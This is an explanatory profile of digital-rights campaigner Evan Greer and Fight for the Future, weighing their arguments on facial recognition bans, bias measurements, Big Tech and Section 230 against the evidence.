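# Evan Greer on surveillance, Big Tech and AI regulation

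## Evan Greer's role at Fight for the Future

Evan Greer is a writer, musician and campaigner from Boston who directs Fight for the Future, a US nonprofit that campaigns on digital rights (privacy, free expression and open access online). Over the past decade, Greer has publicly argued for net neutrality, a ban on facial recognition and keeping the law that shields websites from lawsuits over users' posts. More recently, Greer has also argued about how governments should regulate AI. Most of this advocacy has been part of Greer's job.

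### A group that grew out of a copyright fight

Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson founded Fight for the Future in October 2011. Congress was then considering the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a Hollywood-backed bill that would have cut off payments, advertising and search listings to websites accused of piracy. In Techdirt's *How The SOPA Blackout Happened* (2022), Cheng recalls that the two founders decided websites should protest by shutting themselves down, as the bill might one day force them to do. They built a widget that blacked out a site and gave its visitors a form for writing to Congress. Tumblr joined a first day of action in November, which by Cheng's count produced close to 100,000 phone calls. On January 18, 2012, at least 115,000 sites took part, including Wikipedia and Craigslist, and Congress shelved the bill within days.

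Those numbers come from a founder. Other groups shared the work, including Public Knowledge, whose Harold Feld credited the result to an alliance between organizations with Washington expertise and organizations plugged into social networks, according to the Benton Institute's *Who really was behind the SOPA protests?*. Cheng also wrote that Congress had seen no significant copyright legislation since then, which is too strong because the Music Modernization Act became law in 2018. Fight for the Future has used the same method ever since.

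Greer made their name in the next big fight, over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block or slow particular sites or charge them extra to reach customers. In September 2014, Greer helped organize the Internet Slowdown, in which thousands of sites displayed a loading symbol to show visitors what slowed service would look like. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted net neutrality rules the next year but voted to repeal them in December 2017. Fight for the Future and its allies then tried to reverse the repeal through the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency decision by simple majority. By February 2018 they had the support of 50 senators and needed one more. They got that vote in May, and a Vice reporter who interviewed Greer that week called Greer and the group "instrumental". But the House never acted, and the repeal took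 effect on June 11. "Hold the obituaries," Greer responded in Fight for the Future's *statement on official date of FCC net neutrality repeal* (2018). The FCC restored the rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

Fight for the Future has stayed small. Its *Jobs* page describes it as "100% remote", and its *Staff* page lists seventeen people, including engineers, a designer and a policy counsel. In its mission statement, *The Future is Ours*, the group promises to be "ruthlessly non-partisan" and to make obscure policy questions resonate "on a visceral level". Greer's public statements fit both promises fairly well. When Democrats won control of the Senate in January 2021, Greer opened a statement with "Democrats have no excuse" (Fight for the Future, 2021). When Donald Trump picked Brendan Carr to chair the FCC, Greer told reporters that Carr was only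 posing as a champion of free speech (Fight for the Future, 2024).

### Director, but not executive director

According to the Fight for the Future staff page, Greer develops the strategy and messaging for all of the group's campaigns, deals with legislators and the press, and directs the response to crises. The page also lists Greer as a member of an advisory board at GLAAD, the LGBTQ media organization, for its social media safety index.

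Fight for the Future's executive director is Sarah Roth-Gaudette, who joined as chief operating officer in 2015 after a career in fundraising and field organizing and took the top post in 2018. The group credits Roth-Gaudette with doubling its budget and staff. Roth-Gaudette seems to run the organization while Greer speaks for it, though the division can't be very sharp in so small a group. Caitlin Seeley George, the campaigns and managing director, leads the day-to-day work against facial recognition and also often talks to reporters about it. Quotations from Seeley George are evidence of the group's position, but not necessarily of Greer's.

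Greer has held three posts at Fight for the Future. They were campaign director soon after the Internet Slowdown, according to Personal Democracy's *Evan Greer*, and had toured as a singer before that. They still had that title on February 12, 2018, in Common Dreams' *Tumblr, GitHub, Patreon, DuckDuckGo Are Latest Web Platforms To Join Operation* (2018). By March 15, when Fight for the Future (2018) welcomed a California net neutrality bill, Greer was deputy director. The first promotion therefore came between those dates, in the same year that Roth-Gaudette became executive director.

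Greer's second promotion, to director, is harder to date. It happened by May 4, 2021, at the latest, and possibly by the first week of January. The group called Greer "director" in its early January 2021 statement on the Senate, and again on January 27 in a release that Common Dreams carried. But on April 14 it used "Deputy Director" in *First-of-its-Kind Letter Calls for Ban on Private and Corporate Use* (2021). It returned to "director" on May 4 in *Spotify, don’t spy* (2021) and kept that title in releases from later that month, June and October. Perhaps someone pasted an old title into the April release, or perhaps the group was using the new one loosely before it became official. Some online biographies still give the 2018 title.

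### Four ways of going on record

Greer's views reach the public through signed essays, statements, coalition letters and quotations that reporters choose, but these sources are not equally good evidence of what Greer thinks.

Greer's essays are the best of this material because an essay leaves room to give reasons and answer objections. According to the biography on the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Evan Greer*, Greer writes often for the Washington Post, CNN, Time and Wired. But an essay can be part of a campaign, and Greer doesn't always write alone. The guitarist Tom Morello, for example, co-wrote a piece with Greer about keeping facial recognition out of music festivals.

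Statements come out faster and tend to give a position with little argument for it. The California statement of March 2018, for example, came out on the day a state senator introduced the bill. Fight for the Future usually says a statement "can be attributed to" Greer, which is a fair description, since the group issues the text and puts Greer's name to it. Because Greer is in charge of messaging, the group's line and Greer's own opinion are often impossible to separate in these statements.

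The text of a coalition letter has to be acceptable to every signer. In April 2021, more than 20 organizations signed a letter asking lawmakers to ban private and corporate use of facial recognition, and several added their own comments. Greer argued that an employee who must accept face scanning to keep a job has not meaningfully consented to it, and neither has a patient who must accept it to get care. In the same release, Seeley George argued that no amount of regulation could make the technology safe. The signers of the January 2021 letter on Section 230 differed more. They all warned Congress against hasty changes, but one of them, Free Press Action, said it was open to "surgical" ones.

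Greer sometimes signs campaign letters personally. In April 2021 Fight for the Future and a musicians' union started a campaign against a Spotify patent on inferring a listener's emotional state, gender, age or accent from speech. They launched it with a video for Greer's song "Surveillance Capitalism" (Fight for the Future, *Musicians and digital rights activists launch campaign targeting Spotify over surveillance patent*, 2021). In reply to an earlier letter, Spotify said it had never used the technology and had no plans to. More than 180 musicians and organizations then asked it to promise never to use, license or sell the technology. Greer signed that letter as a musician and commented on it as director. Spotify did not answer by the deadline, and Greer called the silence "completely unacceptable" in a further statement (Fight for the Future, 2021). The song got the campaign attention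 and helped bring in other artists, but the quoted comments are better evidence of what Greer thinks about voice analysis.

Press quotations need the most care. A reporter chooses both the question and the sentence to print, which may be one line from a long call. A quotation may also come straight from a press release. The release on Carr's nomination included a ready-made quotation, a phone number and an offer of interviews. A quotation in a news story can show that Greer had taken a position by a certain date, but it rarely shows the reasoning behind it.

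### How facial recognition works

Much of Greer's writing concerns facial recognition, software that turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces to identify or verify a person. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a recognition algorithm has three parts. A detector finds the face in a photograph or video frame, straightens it, and shrinks it to a square sometimes only 112 pixels on a side, too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then converts the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Finally, a comparator scores the similarity of two templates, often between 0 and 1.

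Developers train the network on photographs of people whose identities they already know. Training adjusts the network's parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, to raise the score when two pictures show the same person and lower it when they show different people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that after enough training, the software can compare faces that were never in the training set.

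The software still produces only a score. Two photographs of a face are never identical, unlike two correct entries of a password, so somebody has to decide how similar is similar enough. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes this last step as comparing the score with a "user-selected threshold". Lowering the threshold makes the software declare more strangers to be the same person, while raising it makes the software miss more true matches. For any given software and set of photographs, the operator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

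How much a false match matters depends on the task. In verification, the software compares two images to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate compares a traveler with a passport photo. In identification, it compares one image with a whole gallery, such as a police force's mug shots, and returns the closest candidates. A false match is more likely in identification because the software makes many more comparisons. If it wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f*, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of *N* strangers is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. When *f* is one in a million, a false match is very unlikely in a single check, but the chance of at least one in a search of a million strangers at the same threshold is about 63%.

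The National Academies reported that the leading facial recognition algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9% of searches of a mug shot database of 12 million people. That figure applies to people who are in the database and posed for standardized photographs, not to suspects who are missing from it. Accuracy drops sharply when the picture comes from a security camera. In one US case, police ran a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months behind bars for an assault someone else had committed. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of March 2026. It blames both the software's errors, which are more common for some groups, including Black people and women, and police who acted on a match without other evidence.

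Two further points matter for the arguments about a ban. Templates are biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify someone, and they are less anonymous than a list of numbers sounds, because an attacker can, with some difficulty, turn one back into an image resembling the original face. Software that guesses a person's age, gender or emotion from a face is also a different technology from facial recognition. *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this characterization and objects that many warnings about facial recognition are really about it. The Spotify patent applied the same idea to voices. Greer has objected to both technologies, but evidence about the accuracy of one is a poor guide to the accuracy of the other.

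### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 is the 1996 US law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what users post and over good-faith moderation. If a newspaper prints a defamatory letter, the person defamed can sue both the newspaper and the letter writer. Someone defamed in an online comment can sue the commenter but generally not the site, because the law bars courts from treating the site as the publisher or speaker of another person's words.

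In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate. Congress wanted to remove that incentive, so it protected sites from liability for taking down, in good faith, material they consider objectionable.

Section 230 doesn't cover what a company writes itself, and it doesn't stop federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims. In 2018 Congress added another exception with SESTA/FOSTA, for content linked to prostitution and sex trafficking. Greer has been involved for years in the fight over whether to narrow the law further. In the January 2021 letter that Common Dreams reported, more than 70 organizations argued that without Section 230 websites could not afford to host ordinary people's opinions, photos and videos.

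*Zeran v. America Online*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1997, shows most clearly what the law does. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an anonymous America Online user posted an advertisement for T-shirts with jokes about the dead, and gave Kenneth Zeran's first name and home phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with it. He received abusive calls and death threats, at one point about every two minutes. America Online took the post down at his request, but new ones appeared. Zeran sued the company for being too slow to act, for refusing to print a retraction and for failing to screen out the later posts.

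The court threw the case out under Section 230. The judges reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make a service liable, a service with millions of users would find it cheapest to delete whatever anyone complained about, true or false. This reasoning is central to the argument for the law. Zeran never learned who wrote the posts, so he could not sue the author either.

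## Essays for a ban on facial recognition, and what followed

In February 2019 Greer criticized the "smart wall" of drones, scanners and risk-scoring software that Democrats in Congress were discussing as an alternative to Donald Trump's border wall. The criticism appeared in a Washington Post essay that Common Dreams (2019) reprinted. The Democrats' proposal included $250 million for the Homeland Security office that runs facial recognition on travelers. Greer's main worry was that such tools don't stay at the border. The travelers' program began in 2004 with foreign citizens and later included Americans, and an aerial camera system built for the war in Iraq was later used over Baltimore. At that point Greer wanted Congress to stop funding such tools, but by July they wanted facial recognition banned.

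### The argument of the 2019 essays

Greer argued for a ban in two essays that year. *Don't Regulate Facial Recognition. Ban It.* appeared in BuzzFeed News in July, as Fight for the Future launched a national campaign. *The Case for an Outright Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* appeared in Upworthy Science in the autumn as one side of a debate. The second essay is better because Greer concedes more in it.

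Police officers who defend facial recognition often argue that it merely speeds up what they already do, comparing pictures with mug shots or license photos. Greer concedes that "they're not wrong" but thinks that doing this much faster, with far fewer people, changes what it is. With software, officers no longer have to choose whom to look for, as they do when they compare faces by eye. The July essay cited recent news that immigration agents were scanning millions of driver's license photos, which would be too many for clerks to compare by hand. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where it required a warrant for long-term phone location records partly because tracking people by phone is so cheap and easy.

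Greer also conceded that companies might be able to fix racial bias, as they promised, but argued that this wouldn't help because at a mass scale the technology is "even more dangerous when it works". Faulty software sends police after the wrong person, but with accurate software and enough cameras, a government can follow anyone it likes. No test result could therefore change Greer's mind about the ban, and the argument doesn't depend on the paragraphs about bias, though they probably persuade the most readers. It also doesn't depend on the July essay's most frightening passage, about cameras that read feelings from a face. This is called characterization, and a ban on facial recognition might not cover it.

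In the most original part of the autumn essay, Greer argued that if the state could enforce its laws every time, people would have no room to break them and so test whether they were just. Greer asked whether a gay rights movement could have formed if the US government had had facial recognition everywhere fifty years earlier, when homosexuality was still a crime. Nobody can test this. Laws against gay sex mostly concerned private conduct, which street cameras would not have seen, and total enforcement might have made a bad law unpopular sooner. But the movement needed bars and meeting rooms, and a camera at the door would have given the police a list of everyone who came. Even the lawyer Jonathan Turley, who took the other side of the debate in Upworthy Science's *Facial Recognition Can Reduce Racial Profiling and False Arrests*, called this chilling effect the greatest concern.

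In September 2019 Jeff Bezos told reporters that Amazon, which sold face-scanning software, was drafting its own facial recognition legislation. Greer saw this, and similar calls from Microsoft, as a lobbying tactic that would let the companies help write the rules and skip the debate about whether to allow the technology at all. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it. Greer had some grounds for suspicion. In 2020 Washington State passed a law that let government agencies use facial recognition under conditions. Microsoft supported it, and the state senator who sponsored it worked for Microsoft.

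Still, a company can back a sensible rule for selfish reasons. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had also all stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to police by early 2021, according to Kate Ruane, then a lawyer at the ACLU.

### Nuclear weapons or lead paint

In nearly every text of this period, Greer argued that facial recognition, like nuclear and biological weapons, is one of the few technologies too dangerous to exist. When Fight for the Future (2019) announced its campaign, Greer asked people to imagine going back in time to stop governments from ever building such weapons.

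The comparison works as a point about timing, because it's easier to stop a technology before police departments, airlines and stores have bought it. Otherwise it is weak. A nuclear bomb can destroy a city in a moment, whereas the harm from facial recognition depends on what somebody decides to do with a match, and a court can sometimes step in or order a database deleted. A ban on the existence of face-matching software would also be very hard to enforce, because software is easy to copy, while bombs need scarce material that inspectors can look for. Nor does the comparison support a single policy, since a 1972 treaty bans biological weapons outright while the main nuclear treaty lets five countries keep theirs. Fight for the Future would also let people unlock their phones with their faces, and nobody proposes a personal-use exception for biological weapons.

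Greer repeated experts' more modest comparison of facial recognition to lead paint in an NBC News essay on schools, republished by Common Dreams as *Why Biden Nominee Miguel Cardona Should Make Sure Facial Recognition Stays Out* (2020). This comparison fits better because lead paint was cheap, useful and already on the walls, and its damage built up slowly and fell hardest on children. The US government could also ban it from homes without anyone having to believe that it threatened civilization.

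### How the demand grew

In July 2019 Greer asked for a federal ban covering government agencies, public places and public contracts with private companies. In the autumn they added that the law should "severely" restrict use by companies and individuals. Fight for the Future's *Congress needs to stop messing around and ban facial recognition* (2020) went further and called for a ban on most private and institutional use as well. By June the group had specified, in *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), that this meant no private use in public places, for surveillance, or without a person's knowledge and active consent. Unlocking a phone would stay legal. The coalition letter of April 2021 presented Portland, Oregon, as the model. Fight for the Future noted that Portland was the only city that had banned private use.

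In June 2020 the group's position depended partly on consent, and ten months later Greer rejected opt-in rules altogether. The two positions are compatible if the concern is power, since a phone's owner can type a passcode instead, while the employee and the patient in Greer's comment on the letter have no such alternative. But Greer also warned against scanning your face to buy a burrito, arguing that most people have no idea of the risks and shouldn't have to judge them. A customer who can pay cash is under little pressure, so this objection rests on people's ignorance of the risks and on the group's fear that harmless uses will get people used to scanning their faces. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use facial recognition every day for tasks such as unlocking phones and opening banking apps. A law based on Greer's position would have to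 distinguish unlocking a phone from paying by face scan in a shop.

Schoolchildren have even less say than workers in whether facial recognition is used on them. Greer called its use in schools "unethical experimentation on children" in a statement that Common Dreams (2020) reported in August, and the NBC News essay repeated the phrase that December. By then dozens of school districts had bought fever-checking devices with built-in facial recognition. Greer asked Joe Biden's nominee for education secretary, Miguel Cardona, to keep the technology out of schools while Congress worked on a ban.

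Lieberman (2020) reported in *New York Banned Facial Recognition in Schools. Will Other States Follow?* that on December 22, the day Biden announced Cardona's nomination, Governor Andrew Cuomo signed a New York law that placed a moratorium on biometric identification in schools until at least July 2022 and ordered a review of the privacy questions. In September 2023 the state's education commissioner made the prohibition on facial recognition permanent.

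### What the bias measurements found

In July 2019, Greer wrote that facial recognition software "systematically" misidentifies women and people of color, but the evidence at the time was weaker than her wording implied. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the first really large test, that much of the public debate rested on two studies of programs that guess a person's sex, which is not facial recognition. All three worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.

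They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from government records of mug shots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. They counted how often each algorithm matched two different people (a false positive) and how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person (a false negative), then compared the rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. They held the match threshold fixed, as most real systems do.

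Greer's claim was mostly right. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, though false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration application photos, East Asians and people from West and East Africa had the most false positives and Eastern Europeans the fewest. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False positive rates were also high for the elderly and for children, which supports what Greer later wrote about schools.

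But the pattern had exceptions. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, and a few database-search programs, including one of the most accurate, showed no detectable gap in false positives. On this evidence, bias is common but not inherent. The study did not test Greer's further claim that the software does worse on people who don't conform to gender stereotypes, because the files recorded only male or female.

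The study also left out surveillance video, which police often have. Many investigators set no threshold. They ask for, say, the 50 closest faces, and the software returns 50 whether or not the suspect is among them. In that case, as Grother and colleagues pointed out, the gaps in false positives don't matter, and the result depends on the person who reviews the list.

Since then accuracy has improved, with the error rate in NIST's mug shot searches falling by a factor of five from 2020 to 2025, but gaps between groups remain. In results from March 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. Among the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. These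 errors occur even with pristine photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists too few faces from a group in the training data as one possible cause.

Database searches show a similar pattern. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, East Asian women set off false alarms about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for error but explains only a small part of the gap. In another example from the same document, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a buyer's choice of algorithm matters a great deal.

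Some people in the field think these ratios exaggerate the differences between groups. Estimates for the smallest groups are noisy, and cameras and labeling errors vary by country. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the company finds a difference of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice. A Homeland Security test of 11 commercial systems found almost no demographic effect in the most accurate ones, according to CSIS's *Questions about Facial Recognition*. The size of the gap depends partly on the type of error, since gaps are much smaller for missed matches than for false matches.

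Fight for the Future's own numbers are less useful. In early 2020 the group scanned faces around Congress more than 13,700 times with Amazon's software. By its account, the software correctly identified one congressman, misidentified seven journalists and 25 Amazon lobbyists, and matched someone to the singer Roy Orbison, who died in 1988. The scan was a good stunt, but we can't learn much from the result because the group did not give the threshold it used for a match. The threshold was also a problem for the ACLU's test, which matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots at the software's default setting of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use 99%.

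Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Ban Facial Recognition at Live Events*, also claims that the programs get the wrong person "up to 98% of the time". That can be true of the alerts even if the programs misjudge very few of the faces they scan. If a camera scans 100,000 passersby, wrongly flags 100 of them, and correctly flags the only two wanted people in the crowd, 98% of its 102 alerts are wrong, but it has misjudged only 0.1% of the faces.

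### Rules instead of a ban

Police can point to results from facial recognition. New York's force made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years of use, police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children, and in 2023 the FBI worked with a US child-protection center to identify or arrest 68 trafficking suspects. Arrests don't always lead to convictions, and the Federation of American Scientists, which collected these figures, doesn't claim that the police would have failed without the software. Still, the figures are evidence against any suggestion that it is useless for public safety. Greer made that claim about mass "dragnet" collection in the autumn essay, without citing a study.

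Turley argued that a ban would send officers back to "eyeballing" suspects, which he considered worse. He cited Australian passport officers who, with good photographs, accepted the wrong person 14% of the time, and argued that better software would mean fewer mistaken stops. But police use the software alongside officers, not in place of them, and people often miss the software's mistakes because the same pictures are hard for both.

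*Regulate facial recognition, don’t ban it*, a Cato Institute post republished under that title in the Washington Examiner, proposed five safeguards as an alternative to a ban: no real-time scanning, limits on whose faces go into the database, openness about code and data, public hearings, and a minimum threshold. It was prompted by events in Virginia, where lawmakers passed one of the country's strictest bans on police use in 2021 and voted to lift it a year later amid fears about violent crime. The author blamed a false choice between a ban and unrestricted use. Researchers writing in Scientific American took a similar middle position and asked for enforceable safeguards.

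Greer replied in February 2020 that weak, "industry-friendly" rules would only speed up the spread of facial recognition, and the group's release added that such rules were meant to calm public opposition. This is a fair answer to Amazon but a weaker one to the Cato list, which doesn't read like something a vendor would draft and starts with a prohibition that would remove much of what Greer fears. Greer's side could object that police could still search stored footage to reconstruct where someone went. The group didn't oppose all partial measures. The same release supported a bill to keep the technology out of public housing, so the group would accept a narrow ban but not rules that allowed use under conditions.

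A case in New York gives Greer some support. Under the police department's written protocol, a special unit checks the picture, and a match counts only as a lead. Officers still arrested Trevis Williams after the software suggested him and the victim picked him out of a photo lineup, though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

### Festivals, and the return through the ticket gate

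Fight for the Future had quicker success with companies than with Congress. In September 2019 it asked music festivals whether they would scan their fans' faces and published the answers in a scorecard, *Facial recognition at music festivals* (2019). Bonnaroo and Austin City Limits said they had no plans to. Coachella's organizer replied that it was "not looking to add to this conversation at this time". Ticketmaster, which had invested in the face-scanning startup Blink Identity, was not using the technology but had not ruled out opt-in use.

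Artists and fans kept campaigning with petitions, social media posts and a boycott of festival sponsors. Within weeks, Greer and Tom Morello declared victory in BuzzFeed News. More than 40 large festivals, now including Coachella and SXSW, had said they had "no plans" to use facial recognition, and Ticketmaster was distancing itself from Blink Identity.

A festival that says it has "no plans" to use facial recognition can adopt it later without breaking its word. By June 2020 the group was describing the same statements more strongly, as confirmation that the festivals "won't use the tech". It's hard to know how much the campaign prevented, because facial recognition was not widespread at US music events, as the group admitted in its scorecard release. Greer and Morello probably scared off some vendors and buyers, but their claim to have "killed the idea" was premature.

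Companies later revived the idea as a way to skip the line. Ticketmaster worked with the company Wicket to offer face-scan entry at stadiums, including those of the New York Mets and the Cleveland Browns. The promoter AEG tried palm scanning at Red Rocks, an amphitheater near Denver, but the venue dropped it after more than 300 artists signed an open letter. Madison Square Garden in New York used facial recognition to identify and turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. The problem in that case came from correct matches, which illustrates Greer's 2019 point about accuracy.

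In 2023 more than 100 artists, including Morello, pledged to boycott venues that use facial recognition at shows, and 25 independent venues promised not to use it. Fight for the Future's *100 artists and venues sign pledge against facial recognition* quotes campaigner Leila Nashashibi, not Greer. The venues' promise is a stronger commitment than a statement of "no plans" to use the technology, but it came from places like the Black Cat in Washington, not the stadiums where the scanners are.

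### The law in late 2026

By Ruane's count, fifteen municipalities and the state of Vermont had banned government use of facial recognition by early 2021. San Francisco and Boston still bar their police from using it, and Portland still bars private businesses from using it in public places. But New Orleans allowed its police to use it again in violent crime investigations in 2022, less than two years after banning it, and California let its moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

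Several states have chosen the kind of regulation Greer argued against. Maryland limits police facial recognition searches to specific serious crimes and requires notice to defense lawyers, while Montana and Utah require a warrant. Private companies face less regulation. The Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years, after false matches led employees to confront and search innocent customers, but the order applies only to Rite Aid.

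The main proposal in Congress has been the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley introduced it in June 2020 with Greer's full endorsement. It would stop federal agencies from using the technology until Congress passed a law allowing it again. State and local police would have to adopt a similar policy or lose access to certain federal grants. Fight for the Future said this "effectively bans" police use, which slightly overstates the bill's effect, since a department could give up the grants and keep using the software. Greer also wanted a second law to cover companies and schools, but Congress has passed neither.

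Markey's 2026 bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, is narrower and targets Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Greer has commented separately on immigration enforcement this year, but Lia Holland, Fight for the Future's campaigns and communications director, gave the group's endorsement in *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act*. Holland called a ban on ICE's use of facial recognition "a great start" and asked for the same ban on state and local governments, and on businesses wherever they serve the public.

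## Statements and letters on Big Tech and Section 230

Greer has called for Facebook's founder to resign and for laws that would end the company's main way of making money. Greer has also spent years defending Section 230, which stops most people from suing Facebook over what its users post. Greer thinks the tech giants need the law least. Many lawmakers describe it as a favor to those companies, which can make Greer's two positions look contradictory.

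### The complaint against Facebook

In May 2019, Fight for the Future started a petition for Mark Zuckerberg to step down as head of Facebook (now Meta). The group admitted that there was no "silver bullet" but argued that Facebook could not fix its problems while he ran it. MIT Technology Review's *People are calling for Zuckerberg's resignation* (2019) gave the petition very little chance of success, and Zuckerberg controlled most of the shareholder votes.

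Greer made the same demand in the Guardian that month and gave 25 reasons, including privacy violations, psychological experiments on users, and tools that let advertisers choose their audience by unlawful or racist criteria. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Calls to End Zuckerberg's Reign over the Internet* quotes the central charge, that Facebook's business model is "fundamentally at odds with democracy and basic human rights". One man's resignation would not by itself have changed that model, because a successor would have inherited it. Greer's later proposals addressed the model itself.

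In October 2020, just before the presidential election, Greer wrote about Facebook's algorithms in an essay for Wired. Researchers were already running experiments on that election with Meta's cooperation. In one experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers gave some of them a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months. Compared with the rest, those users spent less time on the site and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but they became no less polarized. In *Studies Keep Finding That Social Media Algorithms Don't Increase Polarization*, Brown (2023) found little evidence in such results that algorithms change political views.

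That result is a serious problem for the claim that the feed turned ordinary voters into partisans. But three months is short, and an average can hide a small number of people whom the feed affected strongly. Greer's complaints about data collection and discriminatory ads also don't depend on whether the feed made voters partisan.

### Who could afford the lawsuits

In January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, more than 70 groups defended Section 230 in a letter that the Urban Justice Center published as *Letter from 70+ human rights and social justice groups* (2021). The groups agreed with lawmakers that Google and Facebook harm the public by harvesting its data, but argued that weakening Section 230 would make the harm worse.

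The argument begins with a concern the judges raised in *Zeran*, that a platform will find it cheapest to delete whatever draws a complaint, lawful or not. In Common Dreams' *Groups Warn SCOTUS May Gut 'Foundational' Digital Rights Law*, Greer later said more bluntly that platforms would moderate in whatever way "their lawyers tell them will avoid lawsuits". Public Knowledge, which signed the letter, also warns in *Section 230 Is Way More Than Just a Social Media Liability Shield* that because platforms are usually liable only for what they know about, some might stop moderating to avoid finding out.

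The posts most likely to disappear are those that powerful people dislike, or that come from people with few other ways to reach the public. The letter's best example is video of police violence, which few platforms would host if police officers could keep suing them over it. The letter also reminded Democrats that Section 230 had helped platforms remove Donald Trump, and that Amazon was relying on the law in court after it stopped hosting Parler, a social network where users had threatened violence.

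*Want to Fix Big Tech?*, a Daily Beast essay that makes the same case at greater length, uses the example of misleading posts about vaccines. The First Amendment almost certainly protects them, so removing the Section 230 shield for health misinformation would not help anyone win a lawsuit. It would only make the losing lawsuits longer and more expensive. The legal costs might force a volunteer forum to close but would barely affect Facebook, which took in about $86 billion in 2020.

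Mark Zuckerberg told a House committee that platforms should keep their Section 230 immunity only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. "Of course Facebook wants to see changes to Section 230," Greer replied in March 2021 in Common Dreams' *Groups Urge Lawmakers Against Gutting of Section 230*, arguing that the changes would "crush competition from smaller and more decentralized platforms". Facebook had earlier backed SESTA/FOSTA, the 2018 exception to the law.

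But Greer left out that Zuckerberg had suggested scaling the requirements to a platform's size. Meta also relies on Section 230 when it is sued, just as small companies do. When Massachusetts sued it for designing Instagram to addict young people, Meta argued that the law also covers how it displays posts, according to Kennedy's *In a lawsuit against Meta, the state's highest court will rule*. Facebook probably wanted to add conditions that it already met, rather than repeal the law. Greer's argument works well against new conditions but less well against full repeal, which would take away a defense Meta uses regularly.

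Scientific American's *A Federal Law That Protects Competition but Permits Hate and Harassment Online* called for Congress to revise Section 230 but accepted much of this. It warned that a bill requiring platforms to remove illegal content promptly would favor companies with "armies of moderators and lawyers".

### The Supreme Court and abortion

In October 2022 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Gonzalez v. Google*. ISIS gunmen had killed an American woman in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube had helped the group recruit by recommending its videos. The question was whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Greer said that weakening the law would be "catastrophic", and that the law was the only thing stopping the attorneys general of states like Texas from setting speech rules for the whole internet.

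Greer's ally Matt Wood of Free Press took a less absolute position. He also opposed using the case to rewrite the law, but he thought platforms should often be liable if they keep amplifying harmful content after someone has told them about the harm.

The Court decided *Gonzalez* in May 2023 without ruling on Section 230. In a companion case about an attack in Istanbul, the justices ruled unanimously that Twitter, Facebook and Google had not aided terrorism merely by hosting and recommending posts. They then sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court, because the family's claim seemed likely to fail for the same reason. Greer got the outcome they wanted, but no ruling that Section 230 protects recommendations. The families lost even without Section 230 being applied, as the Daily Beast essay would have predicted, but only after years of litigation.

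After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, several states considered bills against online information about it. This gave Greer a more urgent reason to defend Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws. In March 2023, in Fight for the Future's *Congress must pause all Section 230 legislation*, Greer asked the Senate to stop work on the law until it had held a hearing on abortion and transgender healthcare. Greer warned that repeal "would immediately allow states to ban information" about both.

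This goes too far. The First Amendment would still protect much information about abortion if Section 230 disappeared. In 1975 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Virginia editor who had printed an advertisement for abortions in New York, where they were legal. Greer's worry is more convincing if it is that websites would remove posts without waiting for a court to rule that they were protected, since a company that hosts millions of posts has little reason to spend years defending one about abortion pills.

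### What SESTA/FOSTA shows

Greer mostly cites the 2018 law SESTA/FOSTA as evidence. According to Common Dreams, in January 2021 Greer called lawmakers "reckless" if they wanted to change Section 230 without first supporting a study of SESTA/FOSTA's effects.

Congress had a serious reason to pass SESTA/FOSTA. Three women said that traffickers had sold them through the classified site Backpage when they were minors, and that Backpage had designed its rules to help the traffickers. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred their lawsuit. The Daily Beast essay objects that Section 230 doesn't protect platforms that knowingly facilitate crimes such as trafficking. That is true in federal prosecutions, but these women had brought a civil suit.

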